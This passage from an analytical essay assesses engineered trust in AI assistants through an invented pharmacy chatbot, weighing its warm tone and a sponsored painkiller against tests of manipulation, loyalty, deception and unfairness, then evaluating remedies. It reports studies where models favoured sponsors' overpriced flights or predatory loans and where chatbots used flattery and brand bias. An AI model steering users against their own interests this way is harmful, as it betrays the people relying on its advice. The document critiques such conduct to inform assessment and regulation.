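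If the pharmacy's customers, given information and time, would agree with the pharmacists' marking, then each right answer they follow moves them towards a choice they would endorse, and each wrong one moves them away. Per 100 questions, the plain version produces 56 good moves and 8 bad ones, and the warm version produces 64.6 and 16.8. The two versions are almost level, with 48 and 47.8 more good moves than bad. Both do much more good than harm by this count, so neither is manipulative overall compared with having no assistant.

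The painkiller is different. When customers are told about the payment and the script, which is part of the information they would have in semi-ideal conditions, the sponsored brand's share falls from 38% to 24%. On that evidence, the warm promotion is manipulative. Complete information would also include the prices and the fact that all five brands contain the same ingredient. The share might then fall well below 22%, and if it did, even the plain version's way of presenting the brands would fail the test.

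Some honest statements fail this test. Suppose a customer believes that cheap brands are inferior and would still believe it after an afternoon's reading. If the assistant persuades her that the ingredient is identical, it has moved her away from the belief she would endorse, so by Tarsney's definition it has deceived her, even though it told the truth. Some dishonest statements also pass, because Tarsney judges the outcome and not the process. If the assistant invented a frightening story to make someone finish a course of tablets, and she would have endorsed finishing it anyway, the story wouldn't count as manipulative with respect to that choice, although Klenk would call it manipulation.

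### Is the company loyal when interests conflict?

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, has power over another person's affairs and must put that person's interests first. The legal scholar Jack Balkin applied the idea to digital companies in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) to explain how the law could protect privacy online without violating the First Amendment. Balkin's *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) bases the duty on people's growing dependence on companies that collect their data, and on how vulnerable this makes them.

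*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2022) proposes a duty that would bar a company from designing digital tools in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it. The duty would apply when a company invites a person's trust and controls her data and what she experiences online, and she exposes her vulnerabilities believing that nobody will harm her.

Loyalty can mean obedience, as when a lawyer follows a client's instructions even though she thinks they are mistaken. It can also mean pursuing someone's best interests, as when a trustee refuses to buy a teenager a sports car with the trust's money. Richards and Hartzog choose the second meaning because most consumers know far less than the companies they deal with. If a customer asked for the expensive painkiller by name, an obedient assistant would sell it to her, while one acting in her best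 interests would at least mention that the others contain the same active ingredient.

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) extends the argument to the developers of AI assistants. He thinks a company takes on the duty when it designs an assistant to seem to act on users' behalf and users reasonably rely on that. The case is strongest where the assistant gives sensitive advice, invites people to share a lot of personal information and expects them to return. An assistant that remembers a customer's prescriptions would probably qualify, but one that answers a single question about a cough might not.

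Lange considers a conflict of interest a breach even if nobody is harmed. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she profits from has done wrong even if the venture succeeds. So the pharmacy is disloyal if it lets the payment shape its recommendations, whatever customers end up buying. Lange treats competence as a separate duty of care, and the loss of accuracy falls under that duty. But he would presumably also call it disloyal if managers saw that customers were acting on twice as many wrong answers and kept the warm version because correcting it would reduce sales.

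The assessor would need the sponsorship contract and the product team's targets. She could also test the assistant in situations where the user's interests conflict with the sponsor's. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides seven such situations. In one, two products are equally good but the sponsored one costs more. In others, the sponsored product has a flaw, or the user wants help with a task that the model could do itself but that a sponsor sells as a service.

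In the main experiment, the instructions encouraged models working as booking assistants to favour certain airlines but did not require it. Eighteen of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight in more than half of trials, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to disadvantaged ones (49%). When a sponsor offered predatory loans, GPT-5.1 recommended them 71% of the time.

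These models are about a year old, and the researchers wrote the instruction, so the results don't show what any real shop's assistant does. But the assessor could easily copy the method by posing as a customer who wants the cheapest painkiller, one who asks whether anybody pays for the recommendations, and one for whom the sponsored brand is unsuitable. Even if the model doesn't follow the company's instruction in any of the three cases, the company still isn't loyal, because it wrote the instruction.

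Supporters of the duty disagree about whether disclosure is enough. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) would let an AI fiduciary disclose a conflict, eliminate it or refuse to serve the user. Lange would require a company to eliminate a conflict if possible, otherwise keep it from influencing decisions, and give up the activity if it can do neither. A clear notice from the pharmacy beside the sponsored brand might satisfy the first standard but not Lange's.

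A loyalty test for earned trust can wrongly fail an assistant or wrongly pass one. If the sponsored painkiller happened to be the best and cheapest, customers who trusted the recommendation would do well, but on Lange's account the company would still have breached its duty. A charity's assistant with no sponsors could pass the test even if it were wrong half the time.

The main criticism of loyalty duties concerns their political effect. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, fear that the idea "invites an enervating complacency" about the power of online platforms and leads people to give up on stronger regulation. They think it does little about companies' market share or business models built on surveillance. They also argue that it could work only by "undercutting directors' duties to shareholders", by weakening fiduciary law, or both. *A General Defense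 of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) quotes this passage and disputes it. In the pharmacy's case, the directors' duty to shareholders might require them to take the sponsor's money even though their duty to customers required them to refuse it.

Lange replies that his version covers only assistants that people use at length, and that it should supplement regulation. His reply answers the complaint about scope better than the one about complacency, because legislators may still pass a loyalty law and stop there. A strict test of loyalty may also fail to help an assessor distinguish the pharmacy from a much worse rival, because nearly every commercial assistant has some conflict of interest.

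### The legal tests on the same facts

There is a strong case that the painkiller recommendation is deceptive. Wu and colleagues note that the FTC has objected to rankings that look objective but depend on undisclosed payments, and a pharmacy's recommendation probably looks objective to most customers. The fall from 38% to 24% suggests that the missing information was material. The company's best reply is that customers may have been reacting to the news about the script, which is another reason to test the two disclosures separately.

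The warm manner in health advice is much harder to challenge as deceptive, because it contains no claim that anyone could check. The company would be making such a claim if it advertised the assistant as 80% accurate while running the warm version. A regulator might also argue that a medicines assistant that is wrong 24% of the time isn't fit for its purpose, but that argument would apply almost as well to the plain version, which is wrong 20% of the time.

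European law on distortion also fits the painkiller case well, since buying a painkiller is plainly a transactional decision. At least 42% of the people who bought the sponsored brand after using the warm version would have chosen another brand with the plain version ((38 − 22) / 38 = 0.42). If the baseline is the warm version with disclosure instead of the plain version, the figure is 37%, so the company would gain little by disputing the choice of baseline.

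For health advice, the law would cover a customer's decision to buy a medicine but probably not her decision to take one she already has at home. The AI Act could cover both decisions, but only if the regulator showed significant harm and persuaded a court that a friendly tone was a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. A dangerous combination of drugs could count as significant harm, but overpaying by $4 does not.

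The painkiller is a weaker case under the American unfairness test than under the other two. The warm version leads 16 more buyers in every 100 to overpay by $4. For a chain that sells a million packs a year, that comes to $640,000, which might count as a small injury to many people.

The company could argue that customers can easily protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, using twelve models. A user request of about 30 tokens removed the sponsor's advantage in all twelve, except when the products were harmful. But a customer has little reason to make such a request if she doesn't know about the payment, so the argument would be stronger if the company had told her.

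### How much does a wrong answer cost?

For the health advice, the unfairness verdict depends on how bad the wrong answers are, because the regulator has to weigh the injury against the benefits. Let the benefit of acting on a right answer be 1, and the cost of acting on a wrong one be *k*. Per 100 questions, the net benefit is

plain version: 56 − 8*k*

warm version: 64.6 − 16.8*k*

The difference between them is 8.6 − 8.8*k*, which is zero when *k* is about 0.98. The warm version is better for customers only if *k*, the harm from a wrong answer, is below that.

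| Cost of acting on a wrong answer (*k*) | Plain version | Warm version | Effect of switching to the warm version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54.4 | 61.2 | +6.8 |
| 1 | 48 | 47.8 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 16 | −19.4 | −35.4 |
| 10 | −24 | −103.4 | −79.4 |

A wrong answer about hay fever may leave a customer sneezing for an afternoon, while a right one spares her a week of it, so *k* is about 0.2 or less. The company can then fairly say that its friendly tone gets people to take good advice. A wrong answer about combining medicines could put her in hospital, so *k* could be much higher. When *k* is between about 3.8 and 7, customers are better off with the plain version than with no assistant, but worse off with the warm version than with no assistant. Above 7, they are better off with no assistant than with either version.

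A few dangerous wrong answers can do most of the harm. Suppose 95% of the wrong answers that people follow do 0.2 points of harm each and the other 5% do 50. The company could truthfully say that the typical mistake is trivial, but the average harm is 2.69 points, and switching to the warm version leaves customers 15 points worse off per 100 questions. The pharmacists should therefore record how dangerous each wrong answer is as well as whether it is wrong. A regulator could then find the warm manner unfair in conversations about drug interactions and allow it in those about hay fever.

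She would also have to show that customers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury. They follow 70% of the wrong advice, which helps her case because it suggests that they seldom recognise the advice as wrong. The company would point out that they could have asked a pharmacist. That is a fair answer if the assistant offers a pharmacist at the right moment, but not if customers use the assistant at night when the shop is closed.

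### Where the verdicts differ

In the table, "fails" means that the test counts against the warm version.

| Test | Warm manner in health advice | Promotion of the painkiller |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Not yet measured | Fails |
| Removal | Fails | Doesn't apply, as none of the brands is a wrong answer |
| Endorsement | Level with the plain version | Fails |
| Loyalty | Depends on why the company kept it | Fails |
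| Deception | Passes | Probably fails |
| Distortion | Mostly outside the law, apart from purchases | Probably fails |
| Unfairness | Depends on the cost of a wrong answer | Fails only if small losses add up to a substantial injury |

The tests mostly give the same result for the painkiller because the case involves a hidden payment, a company that profits and a measurable change in what people buy. At least one of these is a fault under almost any account of what is wrong with engineered trust.

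The tests give different results for the health advice because they measure different things. The removal test compares how strongly the tone affects people who get right advice and people who get wrong advice, regardless of how often each occurs. The endorsement test, as applied here, adds up all the results, so the many right answers offset the wrong ones. The unfairness test also adds them up but gives dangerous mistakes more weight. For deception, these effects matter only if the regulator can find a false claim or a misleading omission. Reporting only that the warm version "failed" or "passed" would hide these differences, so an assessor should name the test and the feature each time.

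A regulator with limited staff would probably pursue the painkiller case, where her evidence is best. If she won and the company dropped its sponsor, customers using the warm version would still act on 16.8 wrong answers per 100 questions.

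## Choosing a remedy that restores accurate trust

The invented pharmacy could easily reduce how often customers act on wrong answers by making them trust the assistant less. Suppose a stern warning above every reply halves customers' reliance on all of the assistant's advice. Or suppose the warning appears only on replies that are probably wrong, and customers heed it.

| | Warm version, no warning | Warning on every reply | Warning on doubtful replies |
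|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice that customers follow | 85% | 42.5% | 82% |
| Wrong advice that customers follow | 70% | 35% | 35% |
| Gap in points | 15 | 7.5 | 47 |
| Right answers acted on, per 100 questions | 64.6 | 32.3 | 62.3 |
| Wrong answers acted on, per 100 questions | 16.8 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Both warnings halve the harm from wrong answers, but the general one also halves the benefit customers get from right ones. An assessor who measured only the harm from wrong answers, or only average trust, could easily choose the worse remedy.

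### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Laws increasingly require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but most users already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

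Without a label, the chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With the AI label it moved them by 13.1 points, and with the instructions by 6.3. Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it, but at least 98% of the unlabelled group also knew they were talking to an AI.

Disclosing the instructions therefore worked much better, although it depends on the company disclosing them honestly, and the effect may fade as people get used to it. It's unclear whether disclosure made trust more accurate. The chatbot had instructions to use facts and evidence, so some of the persuasion may have been deserved, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't test whether people resisted bad arguments more than good ones.

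Warnings about flattery have been less effective. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a plain AI disclosure again had no measurable effect. Labels that explained the flattery lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how much the AI's advice swayed people. A company could still cite the lower trust scores as proof that its label works.

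Repeatedly reminding users that a companion chatbot isn't human might do harm. In the interview *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Celeste Campos-Castillo, who wrote a commentary on reminders with Linnea Laestadius, says there is no clear evidence that they prevent attachment. This is because people who feel close to a chatbot already know what it is. Some confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them, so a reminder could encourage them to share more intimate details, which strengthens attachment.

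Reminders that a chatbot isn't human can also hurt people who have nobody else. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), who had told a chatbot about her fear of losing her boyfriend, said, "I feel sad that I'm talking to an AI". Campos-Castillo and Laestadius were giving an opinion and hadn't tested reminders. They think reminders may still be useful in some contexts if companies word and time them carefully, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Regulators who require a reminder every three hours should at least have someone test the wording first on users who are attached to a chatbot.

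### Explaining limits and showing uncertainty

A company can also describe the model's weaknesses before people use it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults 15 predictions from a skin-cancer classifier. Beforehand, some got only a basic introduction and others saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions. One group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the classifier's prediction. Only this disclosure had a reliable effect on calibration, and the effect was small and varied with how calibration was measured.

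The cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in the calibration of their ratings, while the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than advance information. But some of that difference may come from how calibration is calculated. Even if everyone had rated every prediction 70 out of 100, their distance from the truth would have depended on how many errors their cases contained. For the trust ratings themselves, the cases explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction added about 5%.

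The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. Participants didn't find out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from.

Uncertainty displays should do better because they can vary with each answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 Americans eight hard medical questions along with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

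| Uncertainty display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Shading on uncertain words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

(Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures, but the score for the whole answer has the smallest gap there too.)

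None of the displays significantly widened the gap or made people's final answers more accurate. Shading made people agree with the AI more often overall. People who saw a score for each reasoning step searched the web for 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty, perhaps because the scores made them feel that the answer had already been checked.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model's overconfidence may be partly to blame. A display can't warn people about a wrong answer if the model gives that answer a low uncertainty score. An assessor should therefore check whether wrong answers get higher uncertainty scores than right ones before paying for a study of how to present the scores. Showing uncertainty may still help, since Steyvers and colleagues found that people could better tell right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's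 confidence.

### Friction and live alerts

Some designs make people stop and think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by asking them to commit to their own answer first. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such steps reduced overreliance on AI in single decisions. It also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such steps failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

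Their own experiment tested friction in longer conversations. A chatbot helped 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation, and used flattery, brand bias or another manipulative tactic at ten planned points. In some versions, an animated dog sat beside the chat. When a separate model detected a tactic, the dog barked, named the tactic and showed a question to prompt reflection. Each group had 30 people.

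| Help that people received | Accepted the chatbot's steered suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% |
| Live alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live alert that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the alert that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. In one choice between two hotels, half of the people without help picked the one that was rated worse and cost more, compared with 13% of those who got that alert. Requiring a reply had no detectable benefit, but the groups were too small to show that it made the alert worse.

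The alert changed what people did without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, so they might be just as easy to steer once the alert is gone.

A lower acceptance rate also doesn't prove better judgement, because the barking may have put people off good suggestions too. The hotel was plainly a bad choice, but the flattering messages paired a compliment with an ordinary suggestion that may have been worth taking. Participants also made choices after ordinary messages, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues report acceptance only for the manipulative ones.

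False alarms make this more likely. For people who got the dismissable alert, the dog barked about four times at messages with no planned tactic and missed about one of the ten planned ones, so roughly a third of its barks were false. Human coders found unplanned manipulation in only 2% of ordinary messages, so it explains few of the extra barks. The team reviews research showing that people start ignoring security warnings they see repeatedly, though changing a warning's appearance slows this down. The study took only 40 minutes, so it can't show whether people would still heed the dog after a month.

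The monitor also has to read every message, and it could steer people as easily as protect them. The researchers therefore want it to run on the user's own device, with independent audits of both the monitor and the chatbot.

### Telling people whether the advice was right

Quick feedback is the remedy with the best evidence for making trust follow accuracy. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students followed a reliable chatbot far more often than an unreliable one only when they received this feedback.

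However, feedback is more expensive than a label because someone has to find the right answer. The pharmacy could have pharmacists review a sample of answers each day, tell affected customers about mistakes, and publish error rates for each subject. Delayed feedback on a few answers might work less well than the immediate feedback in the experiments. A good record can also make people too trusting, as when students gave up correct answers because a previously reliable chatbot disagreed. The pharmacy would need to update its error rates whenever it changed the model.

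### Changing the product

The remedies so far mostly try to make users more careful with the same product. Many recommendations from Joshi and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology would change the product itself. They report no trials of these changes, but earlier experiments are relevant to some of them.

| Recommendation | Closest experimental evidence |
|---|---|
| Make simulated emotion opt-in | Kirk and colleagues found more attachment to warmer models, but didn't test an opt-in |
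| Let conversations end naturally, without guilt or distress | People left sooner after a plain farewell than after any of De Freitas and colleagues' tactics |
| Label sponsored content | Labels and a warning made no significant difference in the bookshop run by Salvi and colleagues |
| Give paid content no design advantages | Without the sales talk, people chose sponsored books less than half as often, even though the chatbot still listed them first |
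| Publish independent scores for flattery | No trial cited |
| Show people how much time they spend | No trial cited |

For sponsorship, the evidence strongly favours removing the sales talk over labelling it. If a company keeps the sales talk, it could try a more specific disclosure, because the political chatbot lost half its influence when people saw its instructions. The bookshop warned only that its chatbot would promote some products. A pharmacy could write, "We have told this assistant to steer you towards brands that pay us." Nobody knows yet whether that would work for shopping, and few companies will volunteer to test it.

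The farewell experiment supports removing pleas and hooks, but it didn't test stopping points earlier in a conversation, such as a companion suggesting a break once the user has finished talking about her day. That suggestion could help her leave, or it could feel like a rejection if she is upset.

Simulated emotion is harder to handle because some people value it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) proposes a compromise for teenagers' companion chatbots, which would be warm and honest about not being human but would never act jealous, needy or distressed when the user leaves. Taking warmth away from people who are used to it can also hurt them. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one user called it "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond", according to Joshi and colleagues. A company that makes a companion less warm should probably do it gradually and tell users why.

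If a model learned flattery in training, the company has to change what training rewards. It can give accuracy more weight than users' approval, or reward warmth only where the task calls for it. It then has to check that the model hasn't learned a subtler tactic instead, as Williams and colleagues' booking model did. Published flattery scores would help outsiders check, as long as companies don't just train their models to pass the test.

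### Who should have to do the work?

Several of these recommendations, like the proposed Digital Fairness Act, give users settings. Domínguez de Olazábal, of European Digital Rights, objects that this makes people responsible for protecting themselves from features that companies design and test to hold their attention. She expects off switches to end up like cookie banners, with confusing menus that annoy people until someone proposes weakening the law. The European Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

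In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. That figure excludes respondents who wanted no action, so it doesn't measure what most Europeans want.

Even very effective user controls help only the people who use them. In *Just Ask for a Table*, the best short request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, but users have to think to type it.

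The best reply to Domínguez de Olazábal is that adults may want a warm assistant, and regulators and designers have little right to overrule them. Making warmth opt-in respects that wish better than a ban does, and protects people who never open the settings better than an off switch does. The opt-in would need a rule against repeated requests, or companies would pester people until they agreed.

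Consent works only for features that people can recognise, so companies should remove hidden sponsorship and flattery for everyone. They should let each user turn endearments and role-play on or off.

### A before-and-after check

An assessor could require the company to test any remedy in four steps:

1. Before the change, the company states what improvement it expects and what result would make it withdraw the remedy.
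2. Outside experts write questions with known answers for the product's main uses, including questions from users who are upset or mistaken, and some where a sponsor's product is a poor choice.
3. The company introduces the remedy for a random half of its users and records how often each half follows right and wrong advice.
4. It measures both halves again after three months, in case people have started ignoring the remedy.

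The random split matters because comparing March with June would also capture the effects of a model update or a news story about chatbots.

To pass, the remedy might have to reduce reliance on wrong advice by at least 10 percentage points and reliance on right advice by no more than 5. At the pharmacy, a trial with one answer per person needs about 360 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point fall in reliance on wrong advice. Showing that reliance on right advice has fallen by less than 5 points takes about 800 people in each group if it hasn't changed, and about 5,400 if it has fallen by 3. Small trials therefore tend to detect a fall in reliance on wrong advice but miss a fall in reliance on right advice. Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed.

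A company can't check users' attachment to a companion chatbot against a known correct level. It could instead compare how long people use the chatbot with how long they had planned to, and ask them about loneliness and distress. A reminder that shortened conversations but left users more distressed would not be a successful remedy.

The pharmacy's general warning would also fail, because it would reduce the share of correct advice that customers follow by 42.5 percentage points. The warning on doubtful replies would reduce it by only 3 points, so it should pass if the trial is large enough and customers still heed the warning three months later.
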